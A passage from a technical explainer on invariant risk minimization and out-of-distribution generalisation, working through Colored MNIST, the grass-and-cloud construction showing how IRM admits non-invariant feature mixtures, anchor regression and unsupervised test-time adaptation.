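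$$A=\tfrac12\big[0.75\,(1-0.889)^2+0.25\,(1-0.308)^2\big]\approx0.065,$$
$$B=\tfrac12\big[0.75\,(1+0.308)^2+0.25\,(1+0.889)^2\big]\approx1.087,$$

and the risk is about $0.065+1.023\,\beta$. The optimal invariant predictor ignores colour, so its line is flat, at an error rate of 25% and a square loss of 0.375.

In the Colored MNIST test environment, $\beta=0.9$. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the ERM rule is wrong there 90% of the time and has a square loss of 0.985. A predictor that ignores the picture and always outputs 0 has a lower square loss, 0.5.

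### Weaker, absent and reversed correlations

| Colour wrong ($\beta$) | Correlation | ERM, 0-1 | ERM, square (halved) | ERM, log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | as in training, on average | 15% | 0.218 | 0.354 |
| 25% | weaker | 25% | 0.320 | 0.491 |
| 40% | weaker | 40% | 0.474 | 0.697 |
| 50% | absent | 50% | 0.576 | 0.834 |
| 90% | reversed | 90% | 0.985 | 1.381 |
| *Invariant predictor, any $\beta$* | | *25%* | *0.375* | *0.562* |

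The ERM rule and the invariant predictor make equally many errors at $\beta=0.25$. Their square losses are equal at $\beta=(0.375-0.065)/1.023$, or about 0.30, and their log losses are also equal at about 0.30. Between 0.25 and about 0.30, the ERM rule makes more errors than the invariant predictor but still has lower square loss and log loss.

ERM therefore stays ahead when the correlation weakens slightly. But it falls behind the invariant predictor well before the correlation disappears, while colour still matches the correct label in most pictures. At $\beta=0.5$ colour is noise, yet the ERM rule still uses it instead of the digit, which would give the correct label 75% of the time. Above $\beta=0.5$ the correlation reverses and the rule does worse than guessing.

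A reversal does not always cause errors. In the other task of Kamath and colleagues, where the digit is wrong only 10% of the time, ERM's decisions follow the digit and its error rate stays at 10% for every $\beta$. Only its confidence suffers. At $\beta=0.9$ its halved square loss is about 0.30, against 0.18 for the invariant predictor. (The paper prints 0.28, but the predictor it lists gives 0.30.)

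Many weak features can do as much damage as one strong one. Take the earlier example with 100 weak non-invariant features, where the Bayes classifier makes 1.3% errors in training. If a new environment multiplies the 100 means by $k$, the error rate of the same classifier becomes

$$F\!\left(-\frac{1+4k}{\sqrt5}\right).$$

With $k=0.5$, the classifier's error rate is 9%, which is lower than the invariant predictor's 15.9%. The two error rates are equal at $k\approx0.31$. With $k=0$, the classifier's error rate is 33% because it now adds up 100 sources of noise, and with $k=-1$ it is 91%. The error rate does not change linearly with $k$ because the shift moves the features themselves instead of changing the proportions of a few fixed kinds of picture.

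### Training risk and slope

ERM minimises the average risk $R(0.15)$, which is the height of the line at a single point. Lines with many different slopes pass through that point, so a developer who knows only that a classifier makes 15% errors in training cannot tell whether it uses the colour rule or a digit rule from an easier task where 15% of digits are misleading. After the reversal, the colour rule will make 90% errors, while the digit rule would stay at 15%.

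Comparing the two environments does give the slope of 1.02, since the square loss of the ERM rule rises by about 0.102 as $\beta$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2.

A low training risk is a warning sign if the developer knows how well the invariant features alone can do. At $\beta=0.5$ colour is useless, so no classifier can have a square loss below 0.375. If a classifier has a lower loss than this in training, its line must rise between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.5$. The lower its training loss, the steeper the line must be.

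### When the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk

In the normal model, the argument for the invariant predictor relied on one possible environment where the non-invariant features are pure noise. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2024) considers a much larger family of environments. It includes every joint distribution of the invariant features $X_1$, the remaining features $X_2$ and the label in which the label depends on $X_1$ in the same fixed way. For example, the mix of animals may change, and so may anything about the backgrounds.

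For any predictor $f$ and any environment $a$ in this family, we can construct an environment $b$ with the same joint distribution of $X_1$ and $Y$, but with $X_2$ drawn independently of both. Since $X_2$ doesn't help predict $Y$ in $b$, the risk of $f$ there is at least that of the best predictor based on $X_1$, which has the same risk in $a$ and $b$. The risk of $f$ in $b$ is therefore at least the invariant predictor's risk in $a$. Since this holds for every $a$, the worst-case risk of $f$ cannot be lower than the invariant predictor's. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) had already proved this for the square loss and continuous predictors.

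The argument does not need a reversal. In the two-bit task it is enough that $\beta=0.5$ is possible.

Toyota and Fukumizu then ask whether solving IRM's optimization problem exactly yields this predictor. They use a strict version of the constraint, which requires the whole distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every training environment. Their proof requires that any featurizer that satisfies this constraint in training also satisfies it in every possible environment. The training environments must together cover all values of $X_1$, and the featurizer's output must have at least as many dimensions as $X_1$. For the square loss, they also assume that the label has a continuous density given $X_1$. For the log loss, they instead assume that $X_1$ never completely determines the label, which rules out the clear photograph of a cow.

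The requirement on featurizers is the hard one to meet. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that it does not hold in general, and that nobody has found conditions on the training environments that guarantee it for their family.

The size of the family of environments also matters. Kamath and colleagues construct a task with two features. Each feature alone has a constant relation to the label, but the two together do not. The first gives a square loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second gives $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$, because a larger $\theta$ makes its uninformative value more common. If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the second feature, even though its worst-case loss is higher than the first's. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) likewise finds that using all the stable features is not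 always best. It proposes estimating the worst-case risk of each subset of stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest.

### If the shift is bounded

The worst-case argument fails if $\beta$ cannot reach 0.5. Suppose the developer knows that colour will be wrong in 10% to 30% of the pictures. The Bayes classifier for $\beta=0.3$ outputs 0.75 in the shared direction of the digit and colour bits when they agree, and 0.125 in the direction of the digit when they conflict. Its risk rises with $\beta$, so its highest risk in this range is at $\beta=0.3$, where no predictor can do better. It therefore has the lowest worst-case risk over this range.

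That risk is 0.328 in halved square loss, against 0.371 for ERM and 0.375 for the invariant predictor. So the best predictor for this range uses colour, but less than ERM does. It classifies by the digit alone and uses colour only to adjust its confidence. The weight on colour shrinks to zero as the upper limit on $\beta$ approaches 0.5. If the developer misjudges the limit and $\beta$ is actually 0.9, the loss is 0.621, which is better than ERM but much worse than ignoring colour.

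Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, make this trade-off adjustable for linear regression. They argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and that full invariance then costs accuracy for protection nobody needs. Their method uses an *anchor*, a variable such as the hospital or the year that influences the data but is not influenced by them. If the anchor is the name of the environment, the objective is

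$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)\;+\;\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

In environment $e$, the residual $Y-X^\top b$ has mean $\mu_e(b)$ and variance $\sigma_e^2(b)$, and $w_e$ is the environment's share of the data. With $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the average square loss, so the result is ERM. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictions that are systematically too high or too low in some environments. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs.

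Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model where environments differ by shifts added to the variables, this objective equals the highest expected square loss over a set of shifts. The set contains shifts in the directions seen in training, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times their typical size. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means specifying how much larger the shifts might be than in training.

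In one of their examples, a hidden variable $H$ affects both the input and the target. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1, but a larger coefficient predicts better in training because $X$ also carries information about $H$. Minimising the anchor objective gives $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. If a new environment replaces $A$ by a fixed shift $t$, the expected square loss is $(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2(1+t^2)+1$:

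| Predictor | Coefficient | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=\sqrt5$ | $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal ($\gamma=\infty$) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

ERM is the best of the three up to a shift of about 1.5, and the causal coefficient is best beyond about 3.5. In between, keeping part of the non-invariant information works best.

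This protection depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden variable $H$, and the causal coefficient does worse than ERM at every shift they plot. If the test data shift in directions that never varied in training, there may be no predictor that does well. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) finds that the worst-case risk of every predictor it considers then grows linearly with the strength of the unseen shift, though more slowly for a predictor that puts no weight on those directions.

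A single $\gamma$ also enlarges the protected set in all directions, which is wasteful if large shifts are rare. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the data come from environments shifted by 1 along one input and 10% from environments shifted by 3 along another. The mean squared shift is 0.9 in both directions. Covering the shift of 3 takes $\gamma=10$, which also guards against a shift of 3 along the first input, where no shift that large occurred. Londschien instead averages the squared mean residuals over only the worst tenth of the environments, and then $\gamma=1$ is enough.

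None of these guarantees covers Colored MNIST, because they concern shifts that add something to a variable, whereas a reversal changes the relation between colour and label. They also assume a linear model, though *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from both the linear version and a tree-based one on intensive-care data, especially for the hospitals least like those in training.

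### Using colour without test labels

At $\beta=0.9$, colour is as informative as it was at $\beta=0.1$. If the reversal were known, a classifier could invert the colour rule and have an error rate of only 10%, compared with 25% for the invariant predictor. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) show in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* how to learn the new relation from unlabelled test pictures. They use the invariant predictor's outputs as provisional labels, which are accurate enough to show which label each colour now predicts.

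For each test picture, the method draws a *pseudo-label* $\hat Y$ at random with the probabilities that the invariant predictor assigns. In the two-bit task it matches the digit bit 75% of the time. Its accuracy is $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$ for both labels. Write $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ for the accuracies on pictures with true label $+1$ and $-1$, which the method can estimate from the invariant predictor's own probabilities. It then fits a model that predicts the pseudo-label from the colour, and corrects the result for the pseudo-label's errors:

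$$P(Y=+1\mid X_2)=\frac{P(\hat Y=+1\mid X_2)+\epsilon_- -1}{\epsilon_+ +\epsilon_- -1}.$$

At $\beta=0.9$, $0.1\times0.625+0.9\times0.375=40\%$ of pictures with colour $+1$ have the pseudo-label $+1$. The formula gives $(0.4+0.625-1)/0.25=0.1$, the true probability of the label $+1$ for these pictures. Finally, the method adds the log-odds from the digit and the colour and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. If both bits are $+1$, the digit contributes $\log 3$ and the colour $-\log 9$, so the label $+1$ has probability 25% and the classifier rightly predicts $-1$.

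The correction requires the invariant and non-invariant features to be independent given the label. Otherwise, agreement between colour and pseudo-label may come from a link between colour and digit that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the test colours match the *digit* bit 90% of the time, whatever the label is. Colour then predicts the label with 70% accuracy and adds no information beyond the digit. But 90% of the pictures with colour $+1$ get the pseudo-label $+1$, so the formula gives 1.3, which the method cuts to 1. The adapted classifier then relies entirely on colour, and its error rate rises from 25% to 30%.

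The invariant features must also carry some information about the label in the test environment. Any amount makes $\epsilon_+ + \epsilon_-$ exceed 1, so the division is possible, but the method needs more unlabelled pictures when the features are weak. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough pictures, the method converges to the best possible classifier for the test environment, provided the model fitted to the pseudo-labels also converges.

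On a synthetic version of the two-bit task with the correlation reversed, ERM reached 9.9% accuracy, IRM 74.9% and the adapted classifier 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On Colored MNIST, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%. The adapted classifier also reached 88.6% on a synthetic task that violates the independence condition. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the test environment, or that some milder condition suffices. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the gains were smaller, two to three percentage points for each style. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well.

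The method needs a batch of pictures from the new environment, so it cannot help with the first one. It also needs an invariant predictor whose probabilities are accurate. Eastwood and colleagues trained theirs with the IRM penalty. If that predictor already relies on colour, its pseudo-labels will carry the old correlation into the new environment.

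## Why does requiring one classifier for all environments not exclude these features?

Requiring one classifier for all environments does not exclude non-invariant features because a featurizer can mix several of them in proportions that cancel out their changes. The argument for IRM's constraint is that a non-invariant feature has a different joint distribution with the label in each environment, so no single final classifier that uses it can be optimal in all of them, and only featurizers that ignore such features are feasible. In the slides for their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues write this expectation as an equivalence, in which the average label given the features is the same in every environment if and only if the featurizer recovers the invariant features. Recovering the invariant features does keep that average the same in their model, but the converse is false because a suitable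 mixture of non-invariant features can keep it the same too.

### Grass and clouds

Suppose pictures of cows (label $+1$) and camels (label $-1$) follow the normal model. The animal provides one invariant feature with $\mu_c=1$, and the background provides two non-invariant features, the amount of grass and the amount of cloud. All variances are 1, and cows and camels are equally common. In the first training environment, the background mean is $\mu_1=(3,1)$, so grass is a stronger sign of a cow than cloud is. In the second, the background mean is $\mu_2=(1,3)$, so cloud is the stronger sign.

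The best coefficient for a single feature is twice its mean for cows divided by its variance. The best coefficient for grass is therefore 6 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so a featurizer that outputs grass alone violates the constraint. A featurizer that outputs grass and cloud separately also violates it, because the best coefficients are $(6,2)$ in the first environment and $(2,6)$ in the second.

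Now let the featurizer output a single mixture of the two features, $p^\top z_e$ with $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. For cows, the mean of this mixture is $(3+1)/\sqrt2\approx2.83$ in the first environment and $(1+3)/\sqrt2\approx2.83$ in the second. Its variance is 1 in both, so the best coefficient is 5.66 in both environments and the constraint holds.

The invariant feature can join the mixture without upsetting this. The two contributions to the log-odds add up to $2z_c+5.66\,p^\top z_e$ in both environments. This gives three feasible predictors with the following error rates:

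| Predictor | Training environments | Background uninformative | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| $p^\top z_e$ alone | 0.23% | 50% | 99.8% |
| Both | 0.13% | 36.9% | 99.0% |

The last entry follows from the distribution of the score. When the background means change sign, the score for a cow has mean $2-5.66\times2.83=-14$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2^2+5.66^2}=6$. The classifier is wrong when this score is negative, which happens with probability $F(14/6)=99.0\%$.

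All three predictors satisfy the constraint, so only the average training risk can separate them, and it puts the optimal invariant predictor last.

The symmetry of this example lets us find IRM's exact solution under the logistic loss. Exchanging grass and cloud exchanges the two environments, so the linear classifier with the lowest average loss must give grass and cloud the same weight. It then uses the background only through $p^\top z_e$, and its best coefficients are 2 and 5.66. ERM over linear classifiers finds this classifier. The classifier also satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM with a linear featurizer has the same solution.

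In both training environments, $p^\top z_e$ has the same joint distribution with the label, as an invariant feature would, so no number of pictures from these two environments could distinguish it from an invariant feature. We could tell them apart with pictures from a third environment, such as one with background mean $(3,-3)$. Grass is as good a sign of a cow there as in the first environment, but $p^\top z_e$ has mean 0 for both labels.

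### The general construction

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a mixture exists whenever there are no more training environments than non-invariant features ($E\le d_e$) and the environmental means are linearly independent, meaning that no mean is a weighted sum of the others. Means drawn from any continuous distribution satisfy the second condition with probability 1.

The construction begins with a vector $q$ that solves one linear equation per environment:

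$$\mu_e^\top q=\sigma_e^2\qquad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

These are $E$ equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution. If $E<d_e$ there are infinitely many, because one can add to $q$ any vector perpendicular to all the means. Take the shortest solution. With the means as the rows of a matrix $M$ and the variances in a vector $s$, it is $q=M^\top(MM^\top)^{-1}s$. Dividing by its length gives a unit vector $p=q/\|q\|$, and with $\tilde\mu=1/\|q\|$ the equations become

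$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\qquad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

The number $\tilde\mu$ measures how strongly the mixture predicts the label, and choosing the shortest $q$ makes it as large as possible. In the example, the equations $3q_1+q_2=1$ and $q_1+3q_2=1$ give $q=(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, with length $1/\sqrt8$, so $\tilde\mu=\sqrt8\approx2.83$.

Since $p$ has length 1, the mixture has variance $\sigma_e^2$. Given the label $y$, it therefore follows the distribution $\mathcal{N}(y\,\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu,\ \sigma_e^2)$. Its best coefficient is

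$$\frac{2\,\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu}{\sigma_e^2}=2\tilde\mu,$$

and the only quantity that depended on the environment has cancelled.

The featurizer outputs $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$. The log-odds of the label given these features are

$$\beta_0+\beta_c^\top z_c+2\tilde\mu\,p^\top z_e$$

in every training environment. One final classifier is therefore optimal in all of them, and the pair is feasible.

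The new predictor is the Bayes classifier for its features, while the optimal invariant predictor omits the last term. By the lemma on omitted features, the optimal invariant predictor has strictly higher logistic and 0-1 risk, both in each training environment and on average. So the exact solution of IRM has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor and must use non-invariant features.

If $E<d_e$, Rosenfeld and colleagues add further directions to the featurizer's output, each perpendicular to all the observed means, until it contains $d_e+1-E$ non-invariant dimensions. The extra dimensions carry no information about the label in training, and the final classifier gives them a coefficient of 0, so all the harm comes from $p^\top z_e$.

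The obvious ways to make the constraint stricter do not remove the problem. Lopez-Paz notes that with the log loss and an unrestricted final classifier, the constraint is equivalent to the label being independent of the environment given the features. The construction satisfies this condition too, because the whole formula for the log-odds is the same in every training environment. Raising the weight $\lambda$ in the penalised version with a linear final classifier does not help either, since the gradient is zero for both predictors. The mixture of grass and cloud violates the requirement on featurizers in Toyota and Fukumizu's optimality proof, because it meets the constraint in training but not in every possible environment.

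The proof also suggests adding environments as a remedy. Each one adds an equation that $p$ must satisfy, and with more than $d_e$ environments the equations generally have no solution.

### Different distributions with the same best classifier

In the first example, the mixture had the same distribution in both environments, but the construction also works when the distributions differ. If the background features in the second environment have variance 2 instead of 1, the equations become $3q_1+q_2=1$ and $q_1+3q_2=2$, which give $p\approx(0.20,\,0.98)$ and $\tilde\mu\approx1.57$. For cows, the mixture then has mean 1.57 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3.14 and variance 2 in the second. A classifier that uses only this mixture has an error rate of 5.8% in the first environment and 1.3% in the second.

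The joint distribution of this feature and the label differs between the environments, but the feature's best coefficient is 3.14 in both because the higher mean and the higher variance offset each other. The original argument for the constraint goes from "the joint distribution changes" to "the best classifier changes" without allowing for this case. Comparing error rates between the environments would expose this particular mixture, but Rosenfeld and colleagues adapt the construction to objectives that penalise differences in risk.

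The mixture can pass the test even when the environments are not similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) warns that featurizers based on spurious features can keep the IRMv1 penalty small when the training environments are highly similar. But in the example with equal variances, the mixture passes the test exactly even though the best coefficient for grass is three times as large in one environment as in the other.

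What matters is the directions in which the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, describe these directions with the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue shows how much the means vary in the direction where they vary least. For grass and cloud the only difference between environments is $(2,-2)$, so

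$$\mathcal F=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 8 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the mixture that passes the constraint. Zhou and colleagues caution that large changes in the individual features can leave some directions almost unperturbed. With equal variances this explains why the number of environments matters. The differences between $E$ means span at most $E-1$ dimensions, so if $E\le d_e$ there is always at least one direction without any variation.

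### How much non-invariant information gets through

A strictly lower risk may be only slightly lower. If the better feasible predictor used very little background information, it would behave almost like the optimal invariant predictor, and the result would have little practical importance.

This happens if the non-invariant features have nearly opposite means in the two environments. Suppose the means are $(3,1)$ and $(-3,-0.8)$, with all variances equal to 1. Grass is then a sign of a cow in the first environment and of a camel in the second. The equations give $q=(-3,10)$, a long vector, so $\tilde\mu$ is only about 0.096. Adding the mixture to the invariant feature lowers the training error from 15.87% to 15.76%, and the error rises to 16.2% after a reversal. IRM would still choose the non-invariant predictor, but the harm would be too small to notice.

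With balanced classes, two numbers determine the outcome. Let $\alpha=\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$ be the strength of the invariant features and $\gamma=\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ the strength of the mixture in environment $e$. The predictor that uses both has the error rates

$$F\!\left(-\sqrt{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}\right)\ \text{in training},\qquad F\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2-\alpha^2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}}\right)\ \text{after a reversal.}$$

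When $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$, the second expression exceeds 50% and the predictor does worse than guessing.

The same comparison of $\gamma$ with $\alpha$ appears in another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues, about a predictor that uses the background and nothing else. They assume again that $E\le d_e$ and that the means are linearly independent. There is then a feasible predictor that uses only non-invariant features and has a lower 0-1 risk than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

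$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ |\beta_0|.$$

In the shorter notation these conditions are $\gamma>\alpha$ and $2\alpha\gamma\ge|\beta_0|$, where $\beta_0$ is zero for balanced classes.

The predictor is the one constructed above without its invariant part, so it adds $\beta_0$ to $2\tilde\mu\,p^\top z_e$ and predicts the sign. It is feasible for the same reason as before. For the risk, Rosenfeld and colleagues write out the error rate of the optimal invariant predictor,

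$$\eta\,F\!\left(-\alpha-\frac{\beta_0}{2\alpha}\right)+(1-\eta)\,F\!\left(-\alpha+\frac{\beta_0}{2\alpha}\right),$$

where one term counts missed cows and the other missed camels. Replacing $\alpha$ by $\gamma$ gives the error rate of the background predictor. They then compare the expressions term by term. Suppose cows are at least as common as camels, so $\beta_0\ge0$. The term for camels is smaller for the background predictor whenever $\gamma>\alpha$. The term for cows is no larger if $2\alpha\gamma\ge\beta_0$ also holds.

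Rosenfeld and colleagues call the second condition effectively trivial. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=2.83$, it fails only if one animal is more than about 286 times as common as the other. The conclusion does not need this condition, which arises only from comparing the two terms separately. Shrinking the stronger feature and adding random noise can give it the same distribution as the weaker one. The best classifier for the stronger feature therefore does at least as well as the best classifier for the weaker one at any class balance, and in the normal model it does strictly better.

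The background predictor shares no features with the optimal invariant predictor, so this theorem shows that a lower value of IRM's objective does not mean a classifier is close to the right answer, as the earlier theorem might have suggested. In the grass and cloud example, IRM's objective is lower for a classifier that uses only the background than for the best classifier that uses only the animal. The classifier that uses both still has the lowest risk of the three, so the theorem does not imply that IRM discards the invariant features. But whenever the background alone predicts the label better than the animal alone in a training environment, reversing the background's correlation with the label there also makes the combined classifier worse than guessing.

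### How strong is the mixture likely to be?

The value of $\tilde\mu$ depends on the geometry of the means, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found no simple formula for it, so they ran simulations. In each of 20 simulations, they drew a shared vector $b$ from a standard normal distribution and then drew each environment's mean from $\mathcal N(b,\,4I)$. The shared vector represents a correlation that tends to hold everywhere, such as cows on grass, and the variation between environments is larger. Every environment had the same variance $\sigma_e^2$. They compared $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ with $\sqrt{d_c}$, which is about the strength of the invariant features if their parameters also come from a standard normal distribution.

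With $\sigma_e^2=1$, the strength of the mixture stayed close to $\sqrt{d_e-E}$. It fell below that of the invariant features at about

$$E\approx d_e-\sigma_e^2\,d_c.$$

With 100 non-invariant and 10 invariant features, the background predictor would have the lower training error until there are about 90 environments, or about 60 if $\sigma_e^2=4$.

Geometry explains the square root. When all variances are equal, $\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ is the distance from the origin to the flat surface that passes through all the means. For grass and cloud this surface is the line through $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, at a distance of 2.83. Each new environment adds a dimension to the surface and leaves $d_e-E+1$ dimensions in which it can stay away from the origin. The shared vector contributes 1 to the squared distance in each of these dimensions on average. The variation between environments partly averages out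 and contributes $4/E$. The squared distance is therefore about

$$(d_e-E+1)\left(1+\frac4E\right),$$

which is close to $d_e-E$ once there are many environments.

The result also depends on the choices behind the simulation. Without the shared vector, the last factor in the formula is $4/E$ instead of $1+4/E$. In the case with 100 and 10 features, the background predictor then loses its lead at about 29 environments instead of about 90. With only five environments, the strength of the mixture would still be about 8.8, against 3.2 for the invariant features. So the shared correlation matters a great deal with dozens of environments but very little with five.

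The result depends on the assumed strength of the individual features, however many environments there are. In the simulation, a typical background feature is at least as informative as a typical invariant one, so the background features together give lower error because there are so many more of them. If all the background means were a fifth as large, the invariant predictor would have the lower error from about three environments up. The simulations make the condition plausible for images, where many background features correlate with the label, but they do not measure real images.

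### The assumptions behind the argument

Lopez-Paz calls IRM doubly underspecified because the training data contain only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited examples, so their result shows the effect of having too few environments, separate from the effect of having too few examples.

On a finite sample, training could only approximate $p$. If $p$ is off by five degrees in the grass and cloud example, the best coefficients in the two environments are about 5.4 and 5.9 instead of both being 5.66, so the constraint fails slightly. But it would also fail slightly for the optimal invariant predictor, because the estimated coefficients differ by chance from one sample to the next. There is therefore no clear reason to expect an approximate test to favor the invariant predictor.

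The theorem assumes that the observation is a linear mixture of the features, which is unrealistic for pixels. But the construction only requires a featurizer that can compute $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ from the picture. A linear featurizer can do this if the mixing is linear, as can a network flexible enough to undo a non-linear mixing. Linearity matters far more for the opposite claim, that enough environments rule out this combination of features.

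The normal distribution does more of the work. The original model also assumes that all non-invariant features have the same variance within an environment and vary independently given the label. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop this and allow any covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$. A mixture $u^\top z_e$, with $u$ scaled suitably, then has the same best coefficient in every environment if

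$$u^\top\Sigma_e\,u=u^\top\mu_e\qquad\text{for every } e.$$

For each environment, the solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin, which is the useless solution $u=0$. With two features, the ellipsoids are ellipses. Two ellipses that cross at the origin must cross at least once more, because a closed curve that enters another has to leave it. Chen and colleagues use differential topology to prove the corresponding result in higher dimensions, that a useful $u$ exists whenever $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent.

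They prove only that this mixture is feasible, and write that IRM can select it if the spurious features separate the labels better. The spurious features do not always do so. Suppose that in the second environment of the original example the variance of cloud is 4 instead of 1. The ellipses cross again at about $u=(-0.06,\,0.73)$, a mixture that consists almost entirely of cloud. Used alone, this mixture has an error rate of 23.3% in the first environment, compared with 15.9% for the invariant feature, and 7.3% in the second. Combined with the invariant feature, it gives error rates of 10.8% and 3.9%, and the non-invariant predictor again has the lower risk in both environments.

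The problem is rarer with discrete features. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that in these cases the average label given the features can match in both environments only if the featurizer has found the causal features. One example is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, for which Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments suffice to identify every invariant predictor. It has a single colour bit, so the featurizer has no other non-invariant feature to mix with it.

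A second colour bit can change this. Let each picture have two coloured patches whose errors are independent given the label. In the first environment, one patch is wrong 10% of the time and the other 30%. In the second, these rates are swapped. The digit is still wrong 25% of the time. A featurizer that outputs the digit and the number of green patches satisfies the constraint exactly, even with an unrestricted final classifier, because swapping the patches does not change how many are green. The best classifier on these features follows the patches when they agree and the digit when they don't. Its error rate is 11.5% in both training environments, compared with 25% for the invariant predictor, but it rises to 71.5% if both patches reverse colour.

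So the failure does not require normally distributed features, but the patch example works only because the two patches exactly swap error rates between environments. If the rates were 10% and 30% in one environment and 25% and 15% in the other, counting patches would no longer satisfy the constraint. The normal model needs no such coincidence, because $p$ can vary continuously and almost any set of means allows a solution.

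### Does training find the better feasible predictor?

The theorems prove that a feasible predictor with lower risk than the invariant predictor exists. In the symmetric grass and cloud example, this predictor is also the exact solution of IRM. In general, the theorems imply only that the exact solution uses non-invariant features, and a training algorithm may stop at a different predictor.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point of the IRM objective. The gradient is zero there, so an algorithm that reached this predictor exactly could stop. They consider this result misleading, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. In an experiment with data from their model, IRM mostly performed like ERM when there were no more environments than non-invariant features. When the two numbers were equal, some runs still found the invariant solution.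 Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that in this case the feasible predictor with lower training risk is a single point instead of a whole subspace, which makes it hard for the optimiser to find.

Other tests of linear models show that the number of non-invariant features does not by itself determine whether training goes wrong. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) kept the number of environments fixed at three and the number of invariant features at five while adding non-invariant features. In one test problem every algorithm's performance fell, as the counting argument would suggest, but in another IRMv1's performance did not fall at all.

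Training can also fail when no better feasible predictor exists. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction that depends on only a few of many inputs, plus one spurious feature whose link to the label varies between environments. Two environments are enough in principle to identify the invariant direction. An exhaustive search would find it from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that found the direction would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is intractable. They do not derive this assumption from established hardness results, and the problems they construct are worst cases.

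## How many training environments are needed to exclude it?

Two environments were too few in the grass and cloud example because the sum of the two features had the same average for cows in both. Suppose a third environment has background mean $(3,3)$ and all variances are still 1. For cows, the mixture $p^\top z_e$ has mean 2.83 in the first two environments and 4.24 in the third. Its best coefficient is 5.66 in the first two and 8.49 in the third, so the mixture violates IRM's constraint.

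Every other mixture of grass and cloud violates it as well. In the three environments, the mixture $b_1\cdot\text{grass}+b_2\cdot\text{cloud}$ has the means

$$3b_1+b_2,\qquad b_1+3b_2,\qquad 3b_1+3b_2$$

for cows. Its variance is the same in all three, so its best coefficient is constant only if these means are equal. The first equals the third only if $b_2=0$, and the second equals the third only if $b_1=0$. Adding the animal to the mixture shifts all three means by the same amount, so it doesn't help.

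With a linear featurizer, IRM's exact solution is therefore the optimal invariant predictor, which misclassifies 15.9% of examples. The classifier that combines the animal with $p^\top z_e$ would misclassify at most 0.13% in each of the three environments, so only IRM's constraint rules it out.

The third environment has to lie off the line through the first two means. At $(2,2)$, which is on that line, the mixture's mean is again 2.83, and a hundred more environments on the line would leave the mixture feasible. (If every future environment also lay on it, the mixture would be a genuine invariant feature and there would be no reason to exclude it.)

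### The general threshold

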